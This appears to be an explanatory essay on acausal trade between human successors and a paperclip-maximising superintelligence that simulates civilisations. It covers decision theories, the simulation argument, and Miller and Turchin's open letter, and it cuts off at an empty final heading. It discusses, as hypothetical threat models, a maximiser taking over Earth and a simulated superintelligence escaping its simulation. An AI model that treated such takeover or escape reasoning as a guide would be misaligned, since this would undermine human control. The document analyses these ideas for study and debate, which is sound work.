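# Acausal trade between humans and a paperclip maximiser that simulates many worlds

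## What acausal trade is and the ideas it rests on

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of exchange between agents who can neither contact nor affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. One unusual application involves a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips. Such a machine has no reason of its own to keep humans alive, but the proposal is that it might treat them well because humans in a world it cannot reach would make paperclips in return.

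*The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious April Fools' Day essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives a short example of acausal trade. A superintelligence in universe A wants to protect all sentient beings, and another in universe B wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser leaves a small, undeveloped civilisation alone, and in return the other superintelligence turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Each gives up something it values little for something it values more, although nothing passes between the two universes.

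### Prediction in place of communication

An ordinary trade needs an offer, an acceptance and some reason for each side to keep its word. In an acausal trade, the parties rely on predicting each other instead. LessWrong, the forum where much of this theory developed, gives the fullest standard definition in *Acausal trade*. Under that definition, the parties can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They cooperate because each knows that the other can predict its behaviour well. They need not be alike or share any goals, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. Each can act on the probability that such a partner exists, and scale its favours accordingly.

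An agent can predict another that it has never observed in two ways. The first is to simulate it. In Alexander's illustration, two players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each player thinks of a deal, checks that the simulated opponent would accept it and stick to it, and then does their part. The second way is to reason about the other agent without simulating it. If you know that an agent wants paperclips and is competent, you can work out a lot about what it would do, much as you can predict that a strong chess player will take an undefended queen.

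The original motivation for acausal trade was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter suggested that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice, and so should cooperate. He called this superrationality. Acausal trade requires the players to predict each other rather than to be alike.

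One party could try to cheat by letting the other commit and then backing out at the last moment. LessWrong's answer is that a good enough predictor would foresee this and never commit. That answer depends on accurate prediction, so a party that cannot predict its partner cannot trade this way. Neither can a party with too little to offer. Present-day humans cannot predict a superintelligence's choices in any detail, so the human side of the bargain falls to human successors, the civilisation descended from humans, with its AI systems, in worlds where humans kept control.

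No one has observed such a trade, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, labels the whole idea speculative.

### Why a paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2003) described an early version of the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His point was that a highly intelligent system can have any goal. The paperclips stand for any aim indifferent to human welfare.

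That indifference makes the maximiser a clean test for acausal trade. It has no sympathy or sense of fairness, so if it spares anyone, it must be for what it gets in return. Because its goal is just a number of paperclips, one can also compare how many it gives up in a concession with how many it gains.

But the trade requires a maximiser whose goal covers worlds it cannot reach. A machine that wants paperclips to exist gains when a stranger in another universe makes one, while a machine that wants to own paperclips does not. Definitions of the paperclip maximiser differ on this point. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* refers to objects in the universe, while an older wording on the Alignment Forum refers to objects in the machine's collection. Even "in the universe" could mean only the universe the machine lives in. Humans often care about things they cannot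 change, such as suffering in the distant past, but whether an AI's goal would extend that far depends on how the goal came about.

### Three ways to decide

If the goal does extend that far, whether the maximiser will give something up for paperclips in another world depends on how it makes decisions. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) sets out a puzzle on which the main decision theories disagree. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You must decide whether to pay after Omega has explained all this and told you that the coin came up tails.

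Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best effects. Under this rule you refuse to pay, because paying cannot change how the coin landed and its only effect is to leave you $100 poorer.

Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news about the world. This often favours cooperation where causal decision theory does not. If your opponent in a prisoner's dilemma thinks as you do, your cooperation is good news about what they will do. But in Nesov's puzzle you again refuse to pay. You already know that the coin fell tails, so learning that you will pay is news only of a $100 loss.

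Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. So you pay, even though you know you can no longer get the $10,000.

The three rules differ in how they calculate expected utility. Here *U* is the agent's utility, *a* is an act and *o* is what the agent has observed. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* lays it out, the evidential rule picks the act with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *o*], the expected utility given the act and the observation. The causal rule replaces *a* with do(*a*), which treats the act as an intervention from outside and ignores whatever led the agent to choose it. The updateless rule drops *o* and picks the policy π with the highest E[*U* |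 π], where a policy is a complete plan of what to do under each possible observation.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first described the updateless rule and shows why it matters for trade between worlds. Dai's agent has preferences about how a whole list of possible worlds should turn out, and it still takes all of them into account after learning that it is in one of them. It treats its choice as affecting any world where something computes or predicts that choice. Each world counts in proportion to its weight, which can be read as a probability or, in quantum versions, as the measure of a branch.

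The maximiser is in a similar position to the person whom Omega asks for money. It controls its world, and sparing the humans there would leave it with fewer paperclips. In other worlds, human successors are in control, and they make paperclips if they predict that the maximiser would spare humans. A causal maximiser does not spare humans, because its actions have no effects in those other worlds. An updateless one compares policies across all the worlds on its list and may well spare them. The evidential case is less clear than in Nesov's puzzle, where tails rules out heads, because seeing one's own world does not rule out that other worlds also exist. If they do, an evidential maximiser can treat its own sparing of humans as evidence that human successors elsewhere make paperclips, unless it has already worked out what they do.

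Philosophers who favour the causal rule think it isn't rational to pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of the updateless rule, Schwarz grants that agents who choose "irrationally" in such puzzles often end up richer, but denies that this makes their choice rational. LessWrong's entry on the mugging describes a variant that supports paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid on the other outcome. Updateless agents leave with $9,900 every time, and agents who refuse leave with nothing. This doesn't settle the original case, where someone who pays on tails ends up worse off and all the benefit goes to a self who never existed.

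The trade depends on how a superintelligence would actually decide. An AI that can rewrite itself might become something closer to updateless, because followers of the causal and evidential rules would, if asked early enough, want to be bound to pay. This argument is weaker than it looks for the causal rule. LessWrong notes that a causal agent sees value in such a commitment only before Omega has scanned it, while the agent's decision can still affect the prediction. A predictor in another universe works out the maximiser from first principles without scanning it, so no commitment the maximiser makes can causally affect the prediction. A causal agent could therefore rewrite itself in many ways and still have no reason to trade with worlds it cannot affect.

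The mugging suggests that acausal trade can work even when prediction is imperfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, paying beats refusing by 5,000 × (2*q* − 1) − 50 dollars on average, which is positive once *q* exceeds 0.505. At these stakes, a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022), a reply to Alexander, argues instead that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. The arithmetic counts against the claim about imperfect simulations, but it relies on Nesov's stipulation that Omega's forecast tracks your choice. For two agents who have never met, someone has to show that any such tracking exists.

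Whether an updateless agent should pay also depends on which predictors it might meet. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* soon invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent might meet either one, then with Nesov's payoffs a policy of paying is better as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. The agent therefore needs some view of which predictors exist and what they reward, and for a maximiser thinking about other universes, that view will be largely guesswork.

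### Not knowing which world one is in

You can also have a reason to pay without adopting a new decision theory. Omega presumably predicts you by running a simulation of you, which also hears that the coin came up tails. If you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation, you have a reason to pay even on the causal rule, because if you are the simulation, your answer causes the original to receive $10,000. On Nesov's figures, a chance of about 1% that you are the simulation is enough. This works only if you care what the original receives. A selfish person might not, but a maximiser whose goal is for paperclips to exist would, because its goal doesn't depend on who holds them.

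This kind of doubt, about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in, is called self-locating uncertainty. A person can have it even while knowing everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's story of an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who could read his own biography and a full description of the building and still not know who or where he was. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) connected this kind of doubt to probability. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes you forget each waking. When you first wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? The fairness of the coin suggests one half, but two of the three possible wakings belong to tails, which suggests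 one third. Whenever copies are involved, the same question comes up of whether the number of situations like yours makes it more likely that you are in one of them.

Bostrom's simulation argument (2003), which he restates in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), applies this kind of counting to humanity's situation as a whole. It concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches technological maturity; mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and someone who cannot tell which group they belong to should bet on the larger. The argument does not show which of the three is true, and Bostrom gives the last only a "substantial probability".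 He adds that a simulation only has to look real to those inside, so it need not reproduce every atom. The simulators need not resemble our descendants either, though he thinks the reasoning is less solid if they don't. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, by Miller and Turchin, is a plea addressed to a paperclip maximiser. A newly built AI may also be unable to tell whether it is in base reality (the world that nobody else is simulating) or in someone's test.

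### Equilibrium

Two parties who can predict each other and are willing to trade must still settle on the same deal. Game theory's basic tool for this is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If both cooperate, either could do better by defecting.

Different outcomes can be stable when players choose policies and other players respond to those policies. In an example from LessWrong, Alice would go to great trouble to hunt down anyone who steals from her. Bob foresees this and doesn't steal. Neither gains by changing policy, although Alice would lose by carrying out her threat if Bob did steal. Cooperation can be stable for a similar reason, if each side's policy is to cooperate only with those it predicts will cooperate. This is called a program equilibrium when the players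 are computer programs that can read each other's code. The relevant concept for acausal trade is a trade equilibrium, which is a pair of policies that sets what each party gives and that neither party gains by changing alone.

There may be more than one. Suppose Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms and each writes down one of two ways to split $100. If they write the same split, each receives their share under it, and otherwise they receive nothing.

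| | Ben writes "Ann 60, Ben 40" | Ben writes "Ann 40, Ben 60" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann writes "Ann 60, Ben 40"** | Ann 60, Ben 40 | nothing for either |
| **Ann writes "Ann 40, Ben 60"** | nothing for either | Ann 40, Ben 60 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. If Ben is going to write the division that favours him, Ann does best to write it too, because she then gets 40 instead of nothing. The same is true for Ben if Ann is going to write the division that favours her. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise, but it is worse for both of them. Even if Ann and Ben are perfectly rational, and each knows that the other is, they may still be unable to deduce what to write.

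An updateless agent can solve this kind of problem when it is playing against itself. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have picked the same amount on the other result. An updateless agent chooses one policy for both results, so it gets $20 every time. Ann and Ben each choose their own policy, and they disagree about which division is better. A paperclip maximiser and human successors would be in the same position, with far more than two divisions to pick from.

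## A paperclip maximiser that simulates young civilisations

A paperclip maximiser can only offer to treat humans well if it has some humans under its control. The obvious case is a maximiser that has taken over Earth while people are still living there, but the humans could also live inside the maximiser's computers. In *Our Reality*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April, James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) argue that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser to learn what it will meet in space. In July they published their open letter to the maximiser, and in the seventh of its nine points they offer it an acausal trade.

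### Why a maximiser would simulate us

A paperclip maximiser expanding through space may encounter superintelligences built by other civilisations, some of which will also be expanding. It can plan better if it can predict their values before it meets them. If it expects many hostile rivals, it should set aside more resources for weapons, and if it expects few, it can make more paperclips. Superintelligences that can infer each other's values could also avoid wars and begin trading before they meet.

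The range of possible superintelligences is enormous, but the range of biological species that could evolve and build one is much smaller. So the maximiser simulates many such species and looks at what they build. Miller and Turchin think it would not run the resulting superintelligence. Doing so would take a lot of computing power and be dangerous, because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to influence the world outside, and real ones might take the simulation as a hostile act. The maximiser also saves computing power by leaving things out, so most of the cosmos and of human history is probably fake, and many apparent people may not be conscious. They also think the simulator's real goal is almost certainly not paperclips.

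The civilisations in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) simulate their own history, but this simulator is unrelated to us and simulates us only as a sample. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) had already suggested a related idea, that an AI would need to simulate its own past to work out which alien AIs it might meet. It gave this as one of about 40 reasons for the AI to keep humans alive.

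Miller and Turchin say that their thesis basically follows from four premises:

1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
2. Humans are a fairly typical high-technology species, so such species often create paperclip maximisers.
3. Paperclip maximisers will spend significant resources on inferring what other superintelligences they will meet. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means.
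4. We are most likely to be in whichever category of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

The fourth premise applies a claim about maximisers to us, and the conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours end in a maximiser, each maximiser simulates *n* such civilisations, and a fraction *c* of those simulations contain conscious people. There are then *f* × *n* × *c* simulated civilisations with conscious people for every real civilisation, and the chance of being in a simulation is *fnc* / (1 + *fnc*). If *f* is 0.1, *n* is a million and *c* is 1, the chance is above 99.99%. If *c* is instead one in ten million, the chance is about 1%.

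### The evidence they offer

Most of the supporting arguments are about coincidences that the thesis would explain. If the creation of superintelligence is the most important event in history, it is odd that we live just before it, and odder that Miller, Turchin and their readers are among the few people preoccupied with it. Neither is odd if most conscious beings live in simulations of that period. The thesis would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, because a species already constrained by aliens isn't worth simulating. It would also explain why we seem to have arisen early in the universe's history. A maximiser created earlier will come to occupy more space, so early civilisations matter more to anyone estimating future rivals.

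Several of these arguments apply equally to any simulator interested in the run-up to superintelligence, and only a few point to a maximiser in particular. One is that our world contains suffering. Many people would think it wrong to create such a world, but a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care. Another is that humanity seems reckless in its race to build AI. Miller and Turchin think that far fewer possible superintelligences share their creators' goals than don't. A simulator therefore needs fewer runs of wise species to cover the possibilities, so a randomly chosen simulated species will probably be unwise.

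Some of the evidence could fit almost anything. Miller and Turchin count both the complexity of our universe and the simplicity of its physical laws in their favour. They argue that an accurate model of the real universe would need the complexity, and that simple laws take little computation. They acknowledge that the second point cuts against the first.

A commenter on *Our Reality* used poker to explain more carefully how a simulator would choose its cases. To test a poker program, you could play 100 million hands. Or you could take 100,000 opening situations, play each 100 times, and then play 1,000 more rounds of only the 10,000 whose results varied most. That takes 20 million rounds, and you can refine further in the same way at later stages of the hand. A maximiser that sampled like this would run extra copies of histories that could easily go either way. We should then expect to see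 important events turn on coincidences, though people notice coincidences in important events anyway. A species that steered firmly towards a predictable outcome would get fewer simulations.

Miller and Turchin also predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or do something that means they will never build one. It might also end if humans guarantee that they will build only one particular kind. There may be noticeable glitches, but not ones that would bias which AI we build, so a friend at OpenAI is less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation. These predictions are hard to test. If the simulation ends, nobody inside will be left to record it. If humans lose control and history goes on, that would normally count against the thesis, but the July letter asks the maximiser to keep the simulation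 running, so it could also mean that the letter worked.

They list eight ways in which the thesis might be false. One is simply that we are not in a simulation, and the other seven bear on particular premises:

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| We are likely to create a paperclip maximiser | We are not going to create one |
| Humans are a fairly typical species | Nothing on the list addresses this directly |
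| Maximisers spend significant resources on inferring their rivals | Game theory may make all superintelligences predictable to each other; estimating directly, without simulations, may be cheaper; if space expands and intelligent life is rare, a maximiser may expect never to meet a rival |
| We are probably in the most populous category of simulation | Efficient simulations may contain no conscious observers; others may run huge numbers of simulations for different reasons; if the universe is infinite, every category may contain infinitely many observers like us, so none is the largest |

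### The trade in the letter

The trade needs less than the essay does. It requires that some maximiser somewhere simulates humans, and that human successors somewhere have good reason to think so. Whether *we* are among the simulated humans makes no difference to whether the two sides would gain from a deal. As Miller and Turchin describe it, "crudely" in their own word, it can be broken into five steps:

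1. The maximiser learns from its simulations what humans are like, and so what they would do in a world where they had kept control.
2. It concludes that such humans would make paperclips if they predicted that it would treat its simulated humans well, and would not make them otherwise.
3. It treats its simulated humans well, by those humans' own standards.
4. In another world, human successors who avoided building a maximiser work out that one like this probably exists and would behave this way.
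5. They make paperclips in their own world.

The events needn't happen in the order of this reasoning. The human successors don't wait to see how the simulated people fare, and the maximiser never counts the paperclips.

As in any acausal trade, the maximiser's goal and decision rule must take account of worlds it cannot affect. Likewise, the human successors must care about simulated people they will never reach. The trade must also meet the exchange condition, which requires that what each side receives is worth more to it than what it gives up, after each is multiplied by the weight of the worlds where it occurs. Suppose maximiser worlds have a weight of 0.8 and human worlds 0.2. A maximiser that gives up one million paperclips to treat its humans well then needs more than four million from the successors in return, since four million would only break even (0.2 × 4 million = 0.8 × 1 million).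 The successors make the same comparison, but what they receive occurs in worlds with four times the weight of their own.

Miller and Turchin hope that the maximiser would need few resources to grant the request. It has already spent the resources to build the simulation, they write, so continuing it would take a negligible amount more. In his 2021 message, which makes a related request, Turchin writes that an AI that controlled a galaxy and spent a millionth of its resources on humanity would be giving it the energy of about 100,000 stars. But a commenter who defended the letter supposed that the maximiser runs "trillions upon trillions" of simulations, and if it has to keep all of them going, even a tiny amount of resources for each could add up to a lot.

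The letter asks the maximiser to treat simulated humans well by keeping the simulation going and improving human cognition and knowledge as far as it thinks safe. If it must end the simulation, the letter asks it to do so painlessly. The letter also suggests that creatures like us would be especially inclined to reward a maximiser that reduced extreme suffering. A commenter objected that the maximiser wants to learn what an undisturbed civilisation does, so it can only help in ways that don't change the result, "confined to dark corners" that journalists and scientists never document. This is less of a problem if the maximiser helps after it has learned what it needs, because there is then no experiment left to spoil. Its only reason to switch the simulation off at that point is to save computing power.

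The first step has a more serious gap. In the essay, the simulations stop around the moment when a species builds its superintelligence, partly because running the superintelligence would be dangerous. But the civilisation that reciprocates good treatment has passed that moment and has a superintelligence of its own to advise it. The maximiser therefore has to predict its trading partner's behaviour without observing it, by extrapolating from people like us to successors who may have thought for thousands of years longer and may have changed their values. Perhaps a superintelligence could do this well, but the simulations alone don't show that it could.

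### Who pays

Simulated humans have no resources of their own to trade, because everything in their world is computation on machines that the maximiser already owns, and a simulated paperclip isn't a real one. Elsewhere in the letter, Miller and Turchin do offer services. Humans could look for blind spots in the maximiser's thinking, attack its plans as a real enemy would, or give it practice in diplomacy. These would be ordinary exchanges, and weak ones, since the maximiser could take the work and then switch the humans off. In the acausal trade, somebody else makes the deal on the simulated humans' behalf and provides what the maximiser gets in return.

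Their behaviour may still matter as evidence. If the maximiser predicts human successors partly by studying simulated humans, then people who take such bargains seriously make it more likely that their counterparts elsewhere would honour them. One reply to a comment on the letter suggests that discussing the trade might shift the outcome to a more favourable equilibrium. That is a lot to expect, since the maximiser will probably never notice the letter, and the reply itself expresses only the hope that writing it "slightly increases the odds".

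The trade also requires someone who wants to make paperclips on our behalf. A maximiser sampling possible species might simulate a humanity that never evolved anywhere, in which case there are no human successors and nobody has a special reason to make them. The letter avoids this by placing the trading partners in other branches of a multiverse, where humans exist outside any simulation. It also suggests that biological civilisations in many branches have built aligned superintelligences, which would reward whoever protected their ancestral lineages. The trade therefore depends on a larger reality than the essay strictly requires. We could be simulated in a single universe with one maximiser and no real humans, but nobody there would have a special reason to make paperclips in return for our protection.

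### Does it matter whether we are simulated?

In the comments on *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Counterfactual Mugging*, rejected the counting behind the fourth premise. Suppose two possible worlds have equal weight. In one, humans live once, in base reality. In the other, a maximiser runs a million simulations of them. By Miller and Turchin's counting, you are almost certainly in the second. Nesov replied that a decision should depend on the probabilities of possible worlds, and that a world doesn't get a million times the weight just because it contains a million copies of your mind. All the copies choose together, and they still shape only one world. He doubted that the probability of being at a particular place within a world is meaningful. He thought that, for now, he should care about the physical world.

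Turchin replied that being in a simulation has practical consequences. Its owners might switch it off, or delete anyone who comes close to discovering the truth. If they are simulating hypothetical species, there may be no base-reality version of us to care about, except perhaps in an infinite multiverse. And if simulations are very common, even a small chance of breaking out or negotiating with the owners might be worth more than trying to prevent extinction in base reality, where it may be nearly inevitable.

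These are good reasons to care whether we are in a simulation, but they don't justify the counting. Nesov can include the risk of being switched off, weighted by how likely the worlds with such simulators are. His objection weakens the essay's conclusion that we are probably simulated, but it leaves the letter's offer largely intact. The exchange condition already uses the weights of worlds, and a maximiser can trade good treatment whether or not its simulated humans are right about where they are.

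Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had earlier posted a similar idea on Twitter, describing it as speculation that he didn't take very seriously. Miller asked him why not, suggesting that if Miles accepted that we may well be simulated and are on course to build a maximiser, he should find it strange to be one of the few people so worried about it. Miles answered that the theory rested on many assumptions and that he distrusted reasoning about which observer one is likely to be. He also thought it made no difference to what he should do, because a simulation is most useful if it works like base reality, which makes the right actions roughly the same in both.

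For most decisions this seems right. Someone working on AI safety should do the same work in either case, since a real civilisation would need it and a simulated one is only informative if it behaves like a real one. Another commenter argued that if somebody is simulating you, it's probably because your choices are correlated with choices that control huge amounts of resources, so you may as well act as if you controlled them. The trade fits that advice, because people can adopt a policy of making paperclips if they keep control of AI without knowing whether they are simulated. Miles's argument is weaker for actions that are only useful inside a simulation, such as writing to its owner. But writing a letter takes little effort, so even a small chance of being simulated might justify it.

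### Cheaper simulations and other simulators

Another objection is that a maximiser wouldn't need to simulate conscious people. Engineers don't simulate cars and aeroplanes molecule by molecule, because they can exploit regularities that reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude. A maximiser that only wanted to know roughly what AI humans would build could use a simple model with no conscious people in it, and so run far more simulations with the same computing power.

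Defenders of the essay replied that our world may be much less detailed than it looks. In a dream you can see a tree and believe in it, although your brain is surely not modelling its molecules. Most of the computation would go into simulating brains, and one commenter guessed that each might need a teraflop (a trillion arithmetic operations per second), or perhaps a hundred times that. The physical surroundings need only be good enough to fool the people in them, with extra detail filled in when someone picks up a microscope. Critics answered that dreams and video games contain obvious inconsistencies, and physicists have found nothing similar in our physics. They also argued that if a maximiser can run many more simple simulations than detailed ones, we should expect to find ourselves in the simplest world that can support conscious beings, and ours seems far more elaborate.

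The replies show that simulating conscious people might take few resources, but not that it would take fewer than a simulation without them, and a maximiser has no other reason to include them. Miller and Turchin concede in their own list that the simulations might contain no conscious people. This is probably the most damaging possibility on the list for the trade, because such simulations would contain nobody to treat well. Human successors could still offer a maximiser resources to create happy simulated people, but the offer would have to cover everything needed to run them, because the maximiser would not already be running them for research.

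Another commenter doubted that watching a species up to its first superintelligence would tell you much about the rivals you eventually meet, which will have developed for far longer. The commenter compared it to studying bacteria to learn the psychology of the humans who will one day evolve from them, and thought that a superintelligence preparing for war would do better to build weapons and study game theory. The reply was that the essay assumes each simulation takes very few resources, and should have said so. Even poor information is worth having if gathering it takes so few resources compared with what is at stake. During the Second World War, for example, the United States would send a long-range bomber just to photograph Japan.

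Other critics accepted the simulations but not the paperclip maximiser. An aligned superintelligence expanding through space would also want to know whom it might meet, so learning that we are simulated would tell us little about whether the simulator is aligned. Miller and Turchin's best evidence against this is suffering, since an aligned superintelligence would presumably hesitate to create so much of it. But a commenter suggested that an aligned AI might hold that existence is good despite moments of suffering, or might simulate history exactly in order to resurrect the dead and compensate them with endless happiness. The essay also allows that many apparent people may not be conscious, so there may be less suffering than there seems.

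If the simulator is aligned with creatures like us, it may treat simulated humans decently without getting anything in return, in which case the trade is unnecessary. If it is aligned with some other species, it may be as indifferent to humans as a paperclip maximiser is, and the human successors would have to offer whatever that species values. The trade with a paperclip maximiser still works as long as some maximisers simulate humans, even if those maximisers are a minority.

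Simulators could also have other motives. One commenter on the essay thought a civilisation was more likely to be simulating us to see how others approach philosophy, because humans are unlikely to come up with a superintelligence that the simulators haven't already considered. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a more manipulative possibility, in which a civilisation simulates people who are about to make pivotal decisions, perhaps millions of times for each real case. People facing such decisions in base reality then conclude that they are probably in one of those simulations, which lets the civilisation influence what they predict. A simulator with this motive may need to simulate only one person's experiences at a time, so it could use less computation than a maximiser that simulates whole civilisations.

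### Simulations run for the sake of trade

Trade is mostly a by-product of research into rivals for Miller and Turchin's maximiser, but Tom Davidson's *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026) makes it central. Davidson observes that a would-be acausal trader should simulate a world like ours, because it is at the point before civilisation can lock in deals. A sceptic in his dialogue replies that the simulators might want entertainment, or might be social scientists exploring alternative histories. Davidson answers that the result would be useful to traders anyway, because any simulation that runs past the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Whoever ran it could sell that information to traders in their own universe, who would then run fewer simulations themselves.

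This would help with the first step of the letter's trade, since a maximiser could buy a prediction of human successors from a neighbour that had simulated them for other reasons. It would also help with the gap after that step, if the neighbour was willing to let its simulations run past AGI. But the argument doesn't establish as much as its title claims. As one reply pointed out, many activities produce information that others could use, and most of it is never sold. Another reply noted that entertainers might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result, which would make their simulations a poor guide to how such worlds usually turn out. A simulation made late in a universe's life, or after everyone had locked in their trades, would have few buyers.

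The main doubt in the replies was about acausal trade itself. Every formal decision theory we have has serious flaws, so nobody can derive acausal trade from one with much confidence. Even if it is possible, the simulators may follow a decision theory that doesn't recommend it, we may have nothing they want, or the deal may take too many resources to arrange. Another participant thought this demanded too much, arguing that you can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. On a first pass, both evidential and updateless decision theory support acausal trade, and even causal decision theory allows some trades based on simulations. It would be enough for some powerful agents to follow any of these theories.

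The doubter answered that for the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought updateless rules were worth investigating, so people are probably still missing important options. People are also bad at finding flaws in philosophical ideas they like. This is a reason for low confidence, but it doesn't make trade less likely, because an undiscovered theory could favour it as easily as rule it out. In the maximiser's case, the more pressing uncertainty is what we have to offer. The letter's answer is paperclips, which assumes that we know what the simulator wants. Miller and Turchin think the real goal is almost certainly something else. If so, human successors would have to work out what it is before they could give the simulator what it wants.

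The doubter's most specific objection was that civilisations could free-ride. There are too many civilisations in the multiverse for anyone to simulate them all, so a trader has to simulate a sample and treat the rest according to the average. A civilisation outside the sample could then benefit from trade without contributing, and if enough of them did so, trade might collapse. Human successors might reason that the maximiser will be kind to its simulated humans because *other* successors contribute, and keep their own resources. One civilisation's decision would barely affect the average, unless many others reason in the same way and reach the same decision.

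The reply was that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilisation could reward only those it sees rewarding the civilisations they simulate, so a free-rider would lose out whenever somebody simulated it. Two civilisations could make sure they observe each other if one inserts its own universe among the simulations that its simulated civilisation runs. The reply did not settle whether civilisations could reach this arrangement, because rewarding those who reward others may be stable once everyone does it, but so may rewarding nobody.

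## A trade between two programs, and why it has many equilibria

The trade in the letter leaves open how many paperclips human successors should make and how much the maximiser should give its humans in return. In a model with two parties, many different answers would work.

### The model

Suppose human successors control worlds with a total weight of *p*, and the maximiser controls worlds with the remaining weight, 1 − *p*. Every world holds one unit of resources. In their worlds, the successors give a share *x* of the resources to paperclips and keep the rest. In its worlds, the maximiser gives a share *y* to humans and turns the rest into paperclips.

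The maximiser's value is linear, so twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. With a deal, its total value is (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*) + *p*·*x*, and without one it is 1 − *p*. So it gains from the deal when *p*·*x* > (1 − *p*)·*y*, which is the exchange condition from the maximiser's side.

Humans get diminishing returns from resources, because the first small share of a world's resources keeps people alive and comfortable and each further share adds less. The model uses the square root of resources, so humans with 1% of a world's resources get 10% of the value they would get from all of it. The successors care about humans in both kinds of world, so their total value is *p*·√(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)·√*y* with a deal and *p* without one.

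If *p* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.01, values chosen purely for illustration, the maximiser gives up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and receives 0.1 × *x*, so it gains if *x* is above 0.09. Humans receive 0.9 × √0.01 = 0.09 in the maximiser's worlds. With no deal they would have 0.1, so they gain as long as their own worlds are still worth more than 0.01 to them, which is true whenever *x* is below 0.99. The successors could give up 10% or 98% of everything they own for the same concession, and both sides would still be better off than with no deal. The upper limit on *x* is 11 times the lower limit.

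| Share the successors pay for a 1% concession | Maximiser's value | Humans' value |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 9% | 0.900 | 0.185 |
| 30% | 0.921 | 0.174 |
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.161 |
| 70% | 0.961 | 0.145 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.100 |

The range of acceptable prices depends on the size of the concession. If the maximiser gives humans 0.01% of its resources, acceptable prices run from 0.09% to about 17% of the successors' resources, a 191-fold range. If it gives 5%, it needs at least 45% in return, and the successors would gain even if they paid everything they have. Once the concession reaches one ninth, or about 11%, no deal is possible, because everything the successors own would at most compensate the maximiser for what it gives up.

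The range is very wide for tiny concessions partly because the square root makes the first small share of resources extremely valuable for its size. A different curve would give different numbers, but some deals will benefit both sides as long as each extra unit of resources is worth less to humans than the one before.

Oesterheld relies on the same kind of gain in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He imagines someone who cares only about suffering and has already removed most of it from their world. They can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to them, or build a happy and interesting society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about other things. In another world, someone who cares about art and interesting things faces the reverse choice. Both people are running out of good uses for their resources. A paperclip maximiser never runs out,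 but the gain requires only one side to have diminishing returns.

If human value is linear too, no trade is possible, because the maximiser gains only if *p*·*x* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*y*, and humans gain only if *p*·*x* is smaller. This could easily be the real situation, since successors who wanted as many happy people as possible might value resources roughly linearly.

Linear parties can still trade if each is better at making what the other wants. The LessWrong post *Acausal trade barriers* describes Clippy, who wants paperclips, and Stapley, who wants staples, and who have no contact with each other. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. If each makes what the other wants, each gets ten instead of one. The model leaves out these gains because it assumes that the usefulness of resources for making paperclips doesn't vary between worlds,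 and neither does their usefulness for people.

### Why no deal is also stable

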